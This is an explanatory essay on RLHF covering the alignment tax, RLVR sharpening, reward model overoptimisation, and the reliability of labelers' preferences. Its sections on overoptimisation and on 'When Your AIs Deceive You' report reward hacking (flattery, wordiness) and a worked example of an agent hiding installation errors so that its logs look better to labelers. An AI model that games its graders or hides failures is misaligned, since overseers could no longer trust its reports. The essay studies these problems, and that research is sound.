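Researchers call a loss of ability caused by alignment training an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues found one when they tested InstructGPT on standard language benchmarks. HellaSwag asks a model to choose a sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and DROP asks questions about a passage that often require some arithmetic. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models without examples in the prompt:

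| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (accuracy) | 78.1% | 75.3% | 74.3% | 80.7% |
| DROP (F1 score) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

The last column shows the results after Ouyang and colleagues added updates during reinforcement learning that made the model better at predicting its original pretraining text. These updates more than reversed the loss on HellaSwag but recovered little of the loss on DROP. The KL penalty does not fully prevent such losses, because it only limits how far the model moves on the prompts used in training. Longer training could also bring losses back. When they trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long, its scores on DROP and another reading test started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

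Most of the fall on DROP came from supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, found a similar pattern in a 1-billion-parameter model that they trained from scratch. Supervised fine-tuning on mathematics lowered its scores on six general benchmarks by an average of 4–8 percentage points, while reinforcement learning on mathematics left them about the same. The reward was based on correct answers rather than human preferences, so this does not show that RLHF is harmless, but it suggests that some of the damage blamed on reinforcement learning happens earlier, during supervised fine-tuning.

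It is also unclear how much of the alignment tax is lost ability. The F1 score measures how closely the words in an answer match those in a short reference answer, so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences can score lower even when its reply is correct.

### What a thousand examples leave out

The main objection to the superficial alignment hypothesis is that some abilities keep improving with more post-training. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares Llama-3 8B fine-tuned on the 1,000 LIMA examples with the same model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of a specific task. The task-specific examples worked much better for both school mathematics and multi-step reasoning questions. If post-training taught only how to talk to users, the LIMA examples should have done nearly as well.

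A defender could reply that the task-specific examples merely showed the model which of its abilities to use. To settle this, one needs to say what it means for an ability to be "already there", and Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a definition. They measure how much information must be added to a model before it reaches a given score:

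complexity of a task, given a model = length of the shortest program that uses the model and reaches the target score

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the model's weights. On this definition, the hypothesis is that short programs are enough for many tasks that would be very complex without the model. Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, so the researchers searched for short ones, and their figures are upper limits on its length.

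One very short program, of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), raised the 32-billion-parameter base model Olmo3 to 72.2% on a test of school mathematics. None of the base models tested had scored above 29.6% unaided. Getting the best performance out of a base model required much longer programs. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 needed about 625 kilobytes for the mathematics test and 3 megabytes for a test of instruction-following. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 1.25 kilobytes made little further difference.

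This is close to a measurement of usability. As plain text, 625 kilobytes is about the length of a 100,000-word novel, far more than anyone would type before asking a question. Someone without the time or skill to find a good prompt gets no benefit from an ability that only a good prompt can reach, so for that person a model that answers properly the first time is a better model.

The same experiment counts against a strict version of the hypothesis. Post-training raised the best score found for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, from 58.4% to 82.8% on mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% on instruction-following. Either the model learned something or the search missed better programs for the base model. The post-training data for both SmolLM3 and Olmo3 included training material for these two tests, which could explain part of the effect. Post-training also includes much more than RLHF,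 so the improvement can't be credited to RLHF alone.

Even when RLHF changes only style, the change can be valuable. Lambert's 2024 Interconnects blog post, *How RLHF works, part 2*, objects to the phrase "just style transfer" because people value style and because style is tied to the information a text conveys. The post also quotes Meta's announcement of Llama 3, which credits training on preferences with large improvements in reasoning and coding. According to Meta, the model could sometimes produce the right reasoning but did not reliably select it, and preference rankings taught it to do so.

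If RLHF mostly selects among abilities a model already has, it also leaves unwanted abilities in place. A model that no longer gives dangerous advice by default may still give it to someone who finds the right prompt.

### Rewards that a program can check

Much of language models' progress in mathematics and programming since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers and typically gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward doesn't depend on a labeler's taste, so a model can't score higher by being more agreeable or better formatted (unless the developers reward format separately).

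These gains are therefore not evidence that RLHF adds skill, but they are relevant to whether reinforcement learning can add skill at all. If reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing abilities even when the reward depends on correctness, there is less reason to expect RLHF to add skill, since its reward depends on what people like.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that it does mostly bring out existing abilities. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then

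pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time. Its pass@1 is 1% and its pass@256 is 92%. Training then raises its success rate to 60% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. Pass@1 rises to 30%, but pass@256 falls to 50%. The model now succeeds far more often on a single attempt but can solve fewer problems, a pattern researchers call sharpening.

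Yue and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions trained by RLVR, using the same prompt for both. On one benchmark after another, the trained models solved more problems with a single attempt at each, but the base models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Results for code and for problems with images followed the same pattern.

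Lucky guesses could inflate a base model's score over many attempts, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On one test of school mathematics, the base model solved 25 problems that it got right less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, at least one solution was sound. The researchers also found that the base models assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's solutions extended the range of problems it could solve.

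### Sharpening or new ability

Bansal and colleagues got a different result by applying reinforcement learning earlier. They saved copies of their 1-billion-parameter model throughout pretraining, then trained each on mathematics problems by supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or one followed by the other. Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning produced sharpening, with pass@1 rising and pass@32 falling slightly. When they applied it directly to the base model, both rose. They suggest that fine-tuning had already trained the model on solutions to the same problems, leaving few new ones to find through reinforcement learning.

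This does not fully answer Yue and colleagues, whose mathematics models had also gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, and the base models in Yue and colleagues' study often needed more than that to catch up. Bansal and colleagues also used small models, and direct reinforcement learning helped less on harder problems unless they added more mathematics to the pretraining data.

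*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) makes a more direct case for new ability. After RLVR, a base model could solve some problems that it had failed in all 256 attempts before training. The paper attributes the overall fall in pass@256 to training too long on problems the model can already solve. When the researchers trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's. A model can therefore gain solutions to some problems even when its overall pass@256 falls. Still, a base model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing all 256, so some of the "new" solutions may have been ones it could already produce, but rarely.

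The results also depend on the training method. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) confirms that a model trained with a standard method solves fewer problems than the base model when both get many attempts. With a modified version of the method, the model became able to solve 6.3% of the problems and lost the ability to solve 2.8%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that choosing training problems by difficulty can also extend a model's abilities beyond those of the base model.

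Studies of the models' internals have not resolved the dispute. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in training and active by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed the model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. Both findings could be right, since a model might develop some new features without changing how it represents errors.

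I think RLVR often sharpens existing abilities and can sometimes add new ones, depending on the problems, the starting model and the length of training. The distinction between sharpening and adding matters less on long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 30% of the time will finish about 3 times in 100 billion attempts. At 99% per step, it will finish 82% of the time. Training that only made each step more reliable would therefore let the model do a task that, in practice, it could not do before.

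## The case that RLHF trains models for approval, not for intent

The more favourable views of RLHF assume that what labelers approve of is close to what users want. Critics accept that the two often coincide, but argue that training drives them apart:

1. The reward comes from people's judgments of a model's outputs.
2. Those people see only part of what matters to the user.
3. Training strengthens whatever raises the judgment, whether or not it helps the user.
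4. The harder the training pushes, the more the judgment and the user's wishes diverge.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes an early case in which researchers used human feedback to train a robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to move in front of the object instead of reaching for it, because the people giving feedback watched flat images of the scene and could not tell the difference.

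Training strengthened the robot movements that people rated highly, including some that only looked right, even though the controller had no concept of fooling anyone. The critics' argument therefore doesn't depend on a model wanting approval or knowing anything about its grader.

Nathan Lambert and Roberto Calandra use the term "objective mismatch" for the wider problem that success at one stage of training does not guarantee success at the next.

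### When a higher score means a worse answer

According to Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Stiennon and colleagues saw this happen when they trained summarising policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty to change how strongly each policy was optimised. They asked labelers to compare the results with the posters' own summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but with more, labelers liked them less and less even though the reward model predicted they would like them more. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' choices.

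Measuring this effect in detail with human judgments would be too expensive for most researchers, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of human judges. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as their "gold" model and treated its score as the true quality of an answer. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They then trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked the gold score.

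"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" optimised answers against a proxy reward model, trained on labels from a "gold" reward model that stood in for human judgement. It used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. With both methods, the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose and then fell.

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. If the starting model's gold score is zero, the curves are

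best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method (b is unrelated to the KL weight β). Roughly, a reflects how much each step improves the answers at first, and b reflects how quickly the proxy becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from its starting point.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, which is zero at d = a/2b. For reinforcement learning it is a − b − b ln d, which is zero when ln d = a/b − 1. Putting these values of d back into the formulas gives the height of each peak.

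| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | a/2b | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | a²/4b | b × e^(a/b − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | a/b | e^(a/b) |

Best-of-n therefore loses all its gain at twice the distance at which that gain peaks, or four times the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning loses it at about 2.7 times its peak distance, or 7.4 times the divergence. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at the starting model, so it can't be right very close to that point, but the alternatives Gao and colleagues tried fitted worse.

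Gao and colleagues chose their formula for best-of-n when they had results only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. This is good evidence for the shape of the curve, at least in their setting, because fitting a formula to existing data is easier than predicting new results.

One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, a small proxy rated "A sponge" highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Of 100 answers, it rated a sentence about tornadoes highest, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Scores on a single question fluctuate a lot, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

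### Why the score comes apart from quality

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. An answer that scores x above average on the proxy will then be better than average by

x × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If noise varies as much as quality does, half of any gain in the score is a real gain in quality. Optimisation improves answers by less than it raises the score, but it never makes answers worse.

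The gold score can fall only if the proxy's errors grow as optimisation changes the policy. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy keeps adding words long after they have stopped helping. They had seen optimised policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

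Larger proxies were harder to overoptimise. With reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for proxies of every size, but b was smaller for larger ones, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 they barely beat chance. Larger policies started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but overoptimised by about the same amount.

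The KL penalty kept the policy from moving as far from its starting point, much as ending the training early would have done, but it did not improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

Collecting fresh labels along the way is more promising. Suppose developers train a new reward model k times, each time covering a distance of d/k, and that a and b stay the same. Adding up the k stages gives

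gold score = d(a − b ln d + b ln k)

Under these assumptions, the peak is k times as far away and k times as high. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down when the stages get very short, but the result still helps explain why developers prefer to keep collecting comparisons of the current model's answers.

Newer methods such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) have no separate reward model to exploit, yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that they overoptimise too. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well when GPT-4's judgments replaced the gold score, although a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. Correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), treats wordiness, flattery and invented reasoning as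 ways to raise the score without improving quality.

How much would more labels help? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They also proved a limit for a simplified case in which the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average improvement cannot exceed

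σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Logarithms grow very slowly. Even if p is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by only about 38%. The divergence worth allowing grows just as slowly, since moving further than the comparisons support risks overoptimisation.

In the experiments, the best gold score a proxy could deliver grew roughly with the square root of ln M, as the theory predicts. For the smallest proxy, ln M itself fitted about as well, so the exact form is uncertain. Either way, the score grew far more slowly than M or even the square root of M. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested this with human labelers or with policies trained by reinforcement learning.

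All these experiments with stand-in judges concern the gap between a reward model and the labels it learned from. Gao and colleagues point out that they don't cover the gap between the labels and what people intend. Their riddle illustrates this second gap. The answer selected as the best of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes, and the gold model, which was supposed to represent the truth, scored it slightly above the correct answer, "A sponge".

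### Judges who see only part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed what happens when labelers lack information. The labelers are otherwise ideal. They share the user's values, supply unlimited comparisons, and choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula. But they see only a record of the model's work, such as a log file, and have to guess the rest. They judge each record by the value they expect given that guess.

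A policy then has a true value, which is how good its results are on average, and an apparent value, which is how good they look to the labelers. With enough comparisons, RLHF selects the policy with the highest apparent value. The two are related by

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Overestimation is the average amount by which labelers rate results too highly, with results they don't overrate counted as zero. Underestimation is the corresponding average for results they rate too low.

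Suppose RLHF selects a policy that is not truly the best, and that the best policy does not have the highest apparent value. The selected policy then looks better than the best one but is worse. According to the equation, this is possible only if it causes more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call the two failures deceptive inflation and overjustification:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy looks better than the best one and makes labelers overestimate it more.
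- Overjustification: the policy makes labelers underestimate it less, but at the cost of worse results.

They prove that at least one of these must occur if the same events always produce the same record. This holds even with unlimited comparisons, so collecting more does not help.

Overjustification is the less familiar of the two. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting detailing last week's work. The adviser is better informed, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

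Their main example is an agent that has installed some graphics drivers and can then install CUDA, which needs them. Stopping after the drivers is worth 1. Installing CUDA successfully brings the total to 11, and a failed installation brings it to −4. The agent can also install CUDA with error messages switched off. If that installation fails, the total is −5 because the user dislikes hidden failures, but the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after the drivers.

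Suppose the installation works half the time, and a labeler who sees no mention of CUDA in the log thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped or to have hidden a failure. She values that log at −2, halfway between 1 and −5, which is still higher than the −4 she would give a visible error. The table shows this case and another in which the installation works 10% of the time and she is 90% sure that a log that doesn't mention CUDA means a hidden failure.

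| What the agent does | True value (50% success) | Apparent value | True value (10% success) | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA, errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs CUDA, errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the 50% case, the best policy is to install CUDA with errors visible, but RLHF selects the policy that hides them. The hiding policy's apparent value is 4.5 (half of 11 plus half of −2), while its true value is 3. The labeler would prefer the installation with visible errors only if she were more than five-sixths sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure.

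In the 10% case, she is suspicious enough that the agent no longer hides errors. Stopping is now the best action, but it looks terrible to her. RLHF therefore selects an agent that openly attempts an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding errors.

The example is deliberately small, and the theorem does not establish how common or serious these failures are. They also depend on the labeler not fully knowing how the agent behaves. If she knew its policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, she could work out its true value without seeing any log, and there would be no gap. Lang and colleagues consider such a labeler unrealistic. But labelers who discovered the trick would presumably become more suspicious, and another round of training could remove it. The argument is strongest for tricks that nobody discovers, which become more likely as agents do longer tasks that people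 don't observe.

Developers could instead account for the labelers' ignorance when they train the reward model. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. The method found the best policy in three of them, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the agent went on hiding errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether error messages are on or off, so developers can't learn which setting the labeler would prefer by comparing logs. The method also requires developers to know what labelers believe when they see each record, and developers rarely know this.

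### Judges who see everything

Casper and colleagues call a problem with RLHF fundamental if a full solution would no longer be a form of RLHF, though they admit that the line between fundamental and tractable problems is blurred. They consider labelers' lack of information tractable, because developers can often show them more. The problems they consider fundamental include that people judge difficult work badly even with all the information and plenty of time, and that people can be misled.

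In one study, people checking a model's summaries had no time limit and still missed more than half of the critical errors. In another, people overlooked security flaws introduced by an AI coding assistant. A model trained on such judgments can be rewarded because of the evaluators' mistakes. For example, evaluators may approve a wrong answer because it sounds confident. Only experiments with human judges can show how often RLHF makes models more misleading.

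Philosophers and some AI researchers argue that even a labeler who saw everything and made no mistakes would supply the wrong kind of information. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* uses the name "preferentism" for the view they reject, that an AI system is aligned when it satisfies people's preferences as far as possible.

One reason is that people construct preferences when they have to choose, rather than consulting a finished ranking of all possible answers. They draw on reasons and values whose weight depends on the situation. Someone may want frankness from a doctor and tact from a friend. A reward model trained on her choices in one setting may not fit the other. A single score also requires a fixed trade-off between frankness and tact, which she may not have.

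A labeler's choice also doesn't show the reasons behind it. Two labelers may both pick the shorter answer, one because it is clearer and the other because she is in a hurry. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) points out that a preference ordering can't record these reasons. Economists have tried to repair preferences by excluding choices made under addiction or by correcting for biases. But deciding which choices to exclude requires a view about what is good for people, which the preferences themselves don't supply.

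Choices alone also cannot separate what people want from the mistakes they make. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a proof that the same behaviour could come from a person who pursues her goals imperfectly or from one who systematically acts against them. RLHF works around this problem by assuming that labelers' errors are random, an assumption that fails when labelers make the same errors.

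*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their roles, such as those for a good assistant, and that the people affected should agree on these standards. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes fine-tuning for still treating preferences "as if they were homogeneous and static".

The objection is weaker for narrow tasks. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts learned rewards where people are willing to weigh everything on one scale, and summarising a Reddit post may well be such a task. The objection is more serious for a general assistant. Written specifications of how a model should behave partly address it, but they do not remove the problem of approval, because an answer that only looks good can still fool whoever applies them.

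### RLHF as a first step

Defenders of RLHF concede much of this. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, a forum post about Casper and colleagues' survey, recounts that in 2023 Christiano called the method a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder alignment problems. He agreed that the consequences of an AI system's actions are hard to evaluate, and that a system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to stop. But he thought it very unclear whether these problems would become fatal before AI had transformed society and changed the prospects for solving them.

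Christiano argues for doing the basic version first partly on practical grounds. Few people will work on how a model might mislead its graders if nobody has built a model that learns from graders. Once one exists, researchers can produce the failure on purpose and study it. Critics worry that RLHF instead hides problems by removing behaviour that looks bad and leaving behaviour that only looks good. He replies that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or give a model deliberately weak judges and have stronger ones check the results.

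More ambitious methods also build on RLHF. In debate, AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. In recursive reward modelling, AI systems help people evaluate the next system's work. Both need a way to train a model on scarce, expensive judgments, and RLHF provides one. Gao and colleagues describe RLHF as a first step towards recursive reward modelling. They see recursive reward modelling as a way to narrow the gap between labels and intent, though one with theoretical limits.

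Some evidence suggests that better judgments allow more optimisation before quality falls. Before RLHF, researchers often scored summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised for ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they optimised for a reward model trained on people's choices. ROUGE also became less accurate as summaries improved. It agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from the supervised models but only about 50%, no better than chance, on those from the RLHF model. The reward models still agreed with labelers 62% of the time.

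This supports the claim that RLHF was progress, but not the claim that any amount of optimisation is safe. Christiano himself warned against treating progress on RLHF as progress on alignment. Much depends on whether help for the judges can keep up with the models they judge, and on the kind of help. An AI assistant that read only the same log as the labeler in the CUDA example would have to guess, as she did. One that checked the computer and truthfully reported a failed installation would lower the apparent value of hiding errors from 4.5 to its true value of 3, and RLHF would then select the agent that leaves errors visible.

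## Whether labelers' choices record what people want

RLHF can bring a model closer to what people want only if labelers' choices reflect it. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and reward models predicted new labelers' choices 69.6% of the time. Both figures are well above the 50% expected from guessing, but they don't show why labelers sometimes disagreed.

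Different kinds of data could produce the same 73% agreement. If 84% of labelers prefer one of the answers in each pair, two labelers will agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73. If all labelers agree on 46% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest, the probability is 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73. A reward model that always predicted the more popular answer would match a single labeler's choice 84% of the time in the first case but only 73% of the time in the second. So 69.6% could be close to the best possible score or well short of it.

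### Asking the same person twice

Having people repeat a comparison helps to distinguish disagreement between people from inconsistency within one person. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of cases. When they had first called one answer slightly better, that fell to 59% (17 of 29). The sample is tiny, but these people agreed with their own earlier choices no more often than InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another.

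They may still have had preferences. Someone who picks her favourite of two responses 80% of the time, independently each time, will repeat her choice 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula allows for this inconsistency, and a reward model can still learn her preference because she picks her favourite more often than the alternative.

Average judgments can also be consistent when individual people's are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected judgments of advertisements in chatbot answers, split them into random halves and estimated people's preferences from each half. The two estimates agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of about 0.97 out of 1. But both halves come from the same crowd and share its biases, such as a preference for answers that agree with people's own views, so the average may be repeatable and still be wrong.

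### Labels with no preference behind them

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some labels do not record a preference. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions even when they have no opinion. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave close to random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that labelers also answer without having an opinion, particularly on questions of value.

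They looked for evidence in two datasets. Ordinary RLHF datasets were less suitable because labelers rarely see the same item twice. In PRISM, people score chatbots' answers out of 100. In *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people in the United States rate how harmful requests are, from 0 to 100. But these scores are not choices between two answers, and the PluriHarms ratings don't concern answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if one person scored two very similar items at least 15 points apart. In PluriHarms, 36% of 673 pairs were inconsistent. In PRISM, 20% of 683 pairs were, but so were 55% of a wider pool of about 44,000, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs are counted. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in the smaller PRISM set, 135 had identical prompts. The answers were also identical in 65 of those 135 but differed at least slightly in the other 70, where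 different scores may have been reasonable.

The clearest examples are 44 cases in which one person gave different scores to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. One person scored a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference, often because the content gave people nothing to have a view about. They attributed another 14 to preferences constructed on the spot. For example, one person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scores of 87 and 54, and may have found it balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Four cases looked like carelessness, and one like a genuine but unsettled view. These judgments depend on how the researchers read each case, and because they selected the cases for inconsistency, the sample can't show how common any of these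 problems is.

PluriHarms also contains three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent apart from their wording.

| Subject of the request | Average harm rating, first wording | Average harm rating, second wording | People whose two ratings differed by over 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Security research | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Nuclear reactor | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

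On security research, many people changed their ratings, but in opposite directions, so the average hardly moved. On the reactor, the change in wording shifted ratings in the same direction, and the averages differ by 15 points. Collecting more labels would not remove that gap. But whether the two wordings are equivalent is a matter of judgment, and only one researcher made that judgment.

### The verdicts that flipped

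The paper's most striking result is that removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. It relies on a different measure of inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated for each person and theme

inconsistency = variance of her ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of requests she rated

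A ratio near 1 means a labeler's ratings varied as much within the theme as across all requests. Labelers with ratios below the median gave harm ratings about 13 points higher, on average, than those above it. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable labelers make the combined verdict more permissive.

However, requests within a theme are not equally harmful. Someone who gives a high rating to a request for methods of self-harm and a low one to a question about preventing it counts as inconsistent, because their ratings vary widely within the theme. Rating every mention of self-harm as dangerous counts as consistent, and people who do this will tend to give higher ratings. The 13-point gap may therefore partly reflect whether people judge each request individually or by its topic.

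The verdicts were also fragile because each came from only five people in the simulations. Compared with sampling from everyone, 17 verdicts changed when all five people came from the more consistent half, but 11 changed when they came from the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether filtering labelers by consistency would improve a reward model.

Evidence also suggests that most of these people had real views. On average, ratings in PluriHarms varied less within themes than they would by chance. PluriHarms also predicted individuals' ratings more accurately by taking account of who the person was than by assuming a consensus, and this would not have improved accuracy if the disagreement were just noise.

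Developers could cheaply check whether their labelers are consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each labeler 5–8% of the items again, and estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Repeats would not catch a labeler who always takes "helpful" to mean "reassuring" when the developer meant "informative". They also would not show whether an answer helped, because a labeler who judges it right away can only predict that, as *RLHS* (2025) points out.

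### Whose labels to collect

Coyne distinguishes three roles for labelers: extending the designers' judgment, giving evidence and exercising authority. Each role calls for different labelers. Evidence has two rows in the table because evidence about a fact differs from evidence about what a community thinks.

| What labelers do | Whom to ask | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | As noise, which the designers can overrule |
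| Give evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise | As a sign that someone is mistaken |
| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | As part of the finding |
| Exercise authority | A random or representative sample of the public | As a conflict to settle fairly, perhaps by majority vote |

A group could gain authority over how a model behaves by representing the public, provided the developer agrees to accept its decisions. Coyne doesn't claim that a lone contractor has this authority.

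InstructGPT's labelers mostly applied the designers' judgment. OpenAI tended to reject applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time, and the researchers answered labelers' questions about hard cases. The labelers' 73% agreement rate with one another may partly reflect how well they had learned the researchers' standards. But screening can't fully explain it, because a second group of labelers who took no screening test agreed with one another slightly more often (77%). Coyne classes the labels of Anthropic's crowdworkers as evidence, partly because Anthropic chose the workers for the sophistication of their conversations and not for agreeing with its researchers.

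Mixing the roles can spoil the labels. OpenAI told its labelers to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but this leaves open whose idea of harm counts. Some labelers may have applied what they took to be company policy, while others applied their own views or their guess at the public's. Coyne thinks such confusion may help explain why agreement among labelers is often low. A developer can also mislead the public by selecting labelers who agree with the company and then presenting their labels as the public's verdict.

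Coyne recommends collecting labels separately for different kinds of questions. People with medical knowledge could check a dose, a cross-section of the community could judge what is offensive, and the designers could choose the model's tone. By the same reasoning, users are the best judges of what they meant, but most labelers never meet them.

### When users want different things

Even if the labelers are the users, pay attention and know what they want, their choices can mislead when different labelers want different things, because a choice shows which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them.

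Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A to answer B by 5 units of benefit, and 40% prefer B by 20 units. B is better on average by 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 5 = 5 units. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a user with a gap of 5 units chooses the answer they prefer 99.3% of the time, and a user with a gap of 20 almost always does. A therefore wins 59.6% of comparisons and gets the higher reward, so RLHF pushes the model towards A.

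Noisier choices would help the reward model rank the answers correctly. If the gaps were 0.5 and 2, A's supporters would choose A 62% of the time and B's supporters would choose B 88% of the time. A would win only 42% of comparisons, so the reward model would correctly rank B first. People who care more choose more consistently, so the strength of their preferences affects the totals unless both camps are nearly certain to choose their favorite.

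Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how bad this can get. They define

distortion = highest average benefit any allowed policy could give / average benefit of the policy that training selects

and look for the worst case over all possible populations of users. If the answer each user likes less is worth nothing to her, A gives an average of 3 units and B gives 8, so a policy that always answers A has a ratio of 8/3, or about 2.7.

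To compare populations, Gölz and colleagues put all benefits on a scale from 0 to 1. Let s be the Bradley–Terry gap between an answer worth 1 and an answer worth 0, so that a higher s means users pick the better answer more reliably. If each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

however many users take part. If users would pick the worthless answer 1% of the time, s is 4.6 and the limit is 2.34. Even the best method might then deliver only 43% of the achievable benefit.

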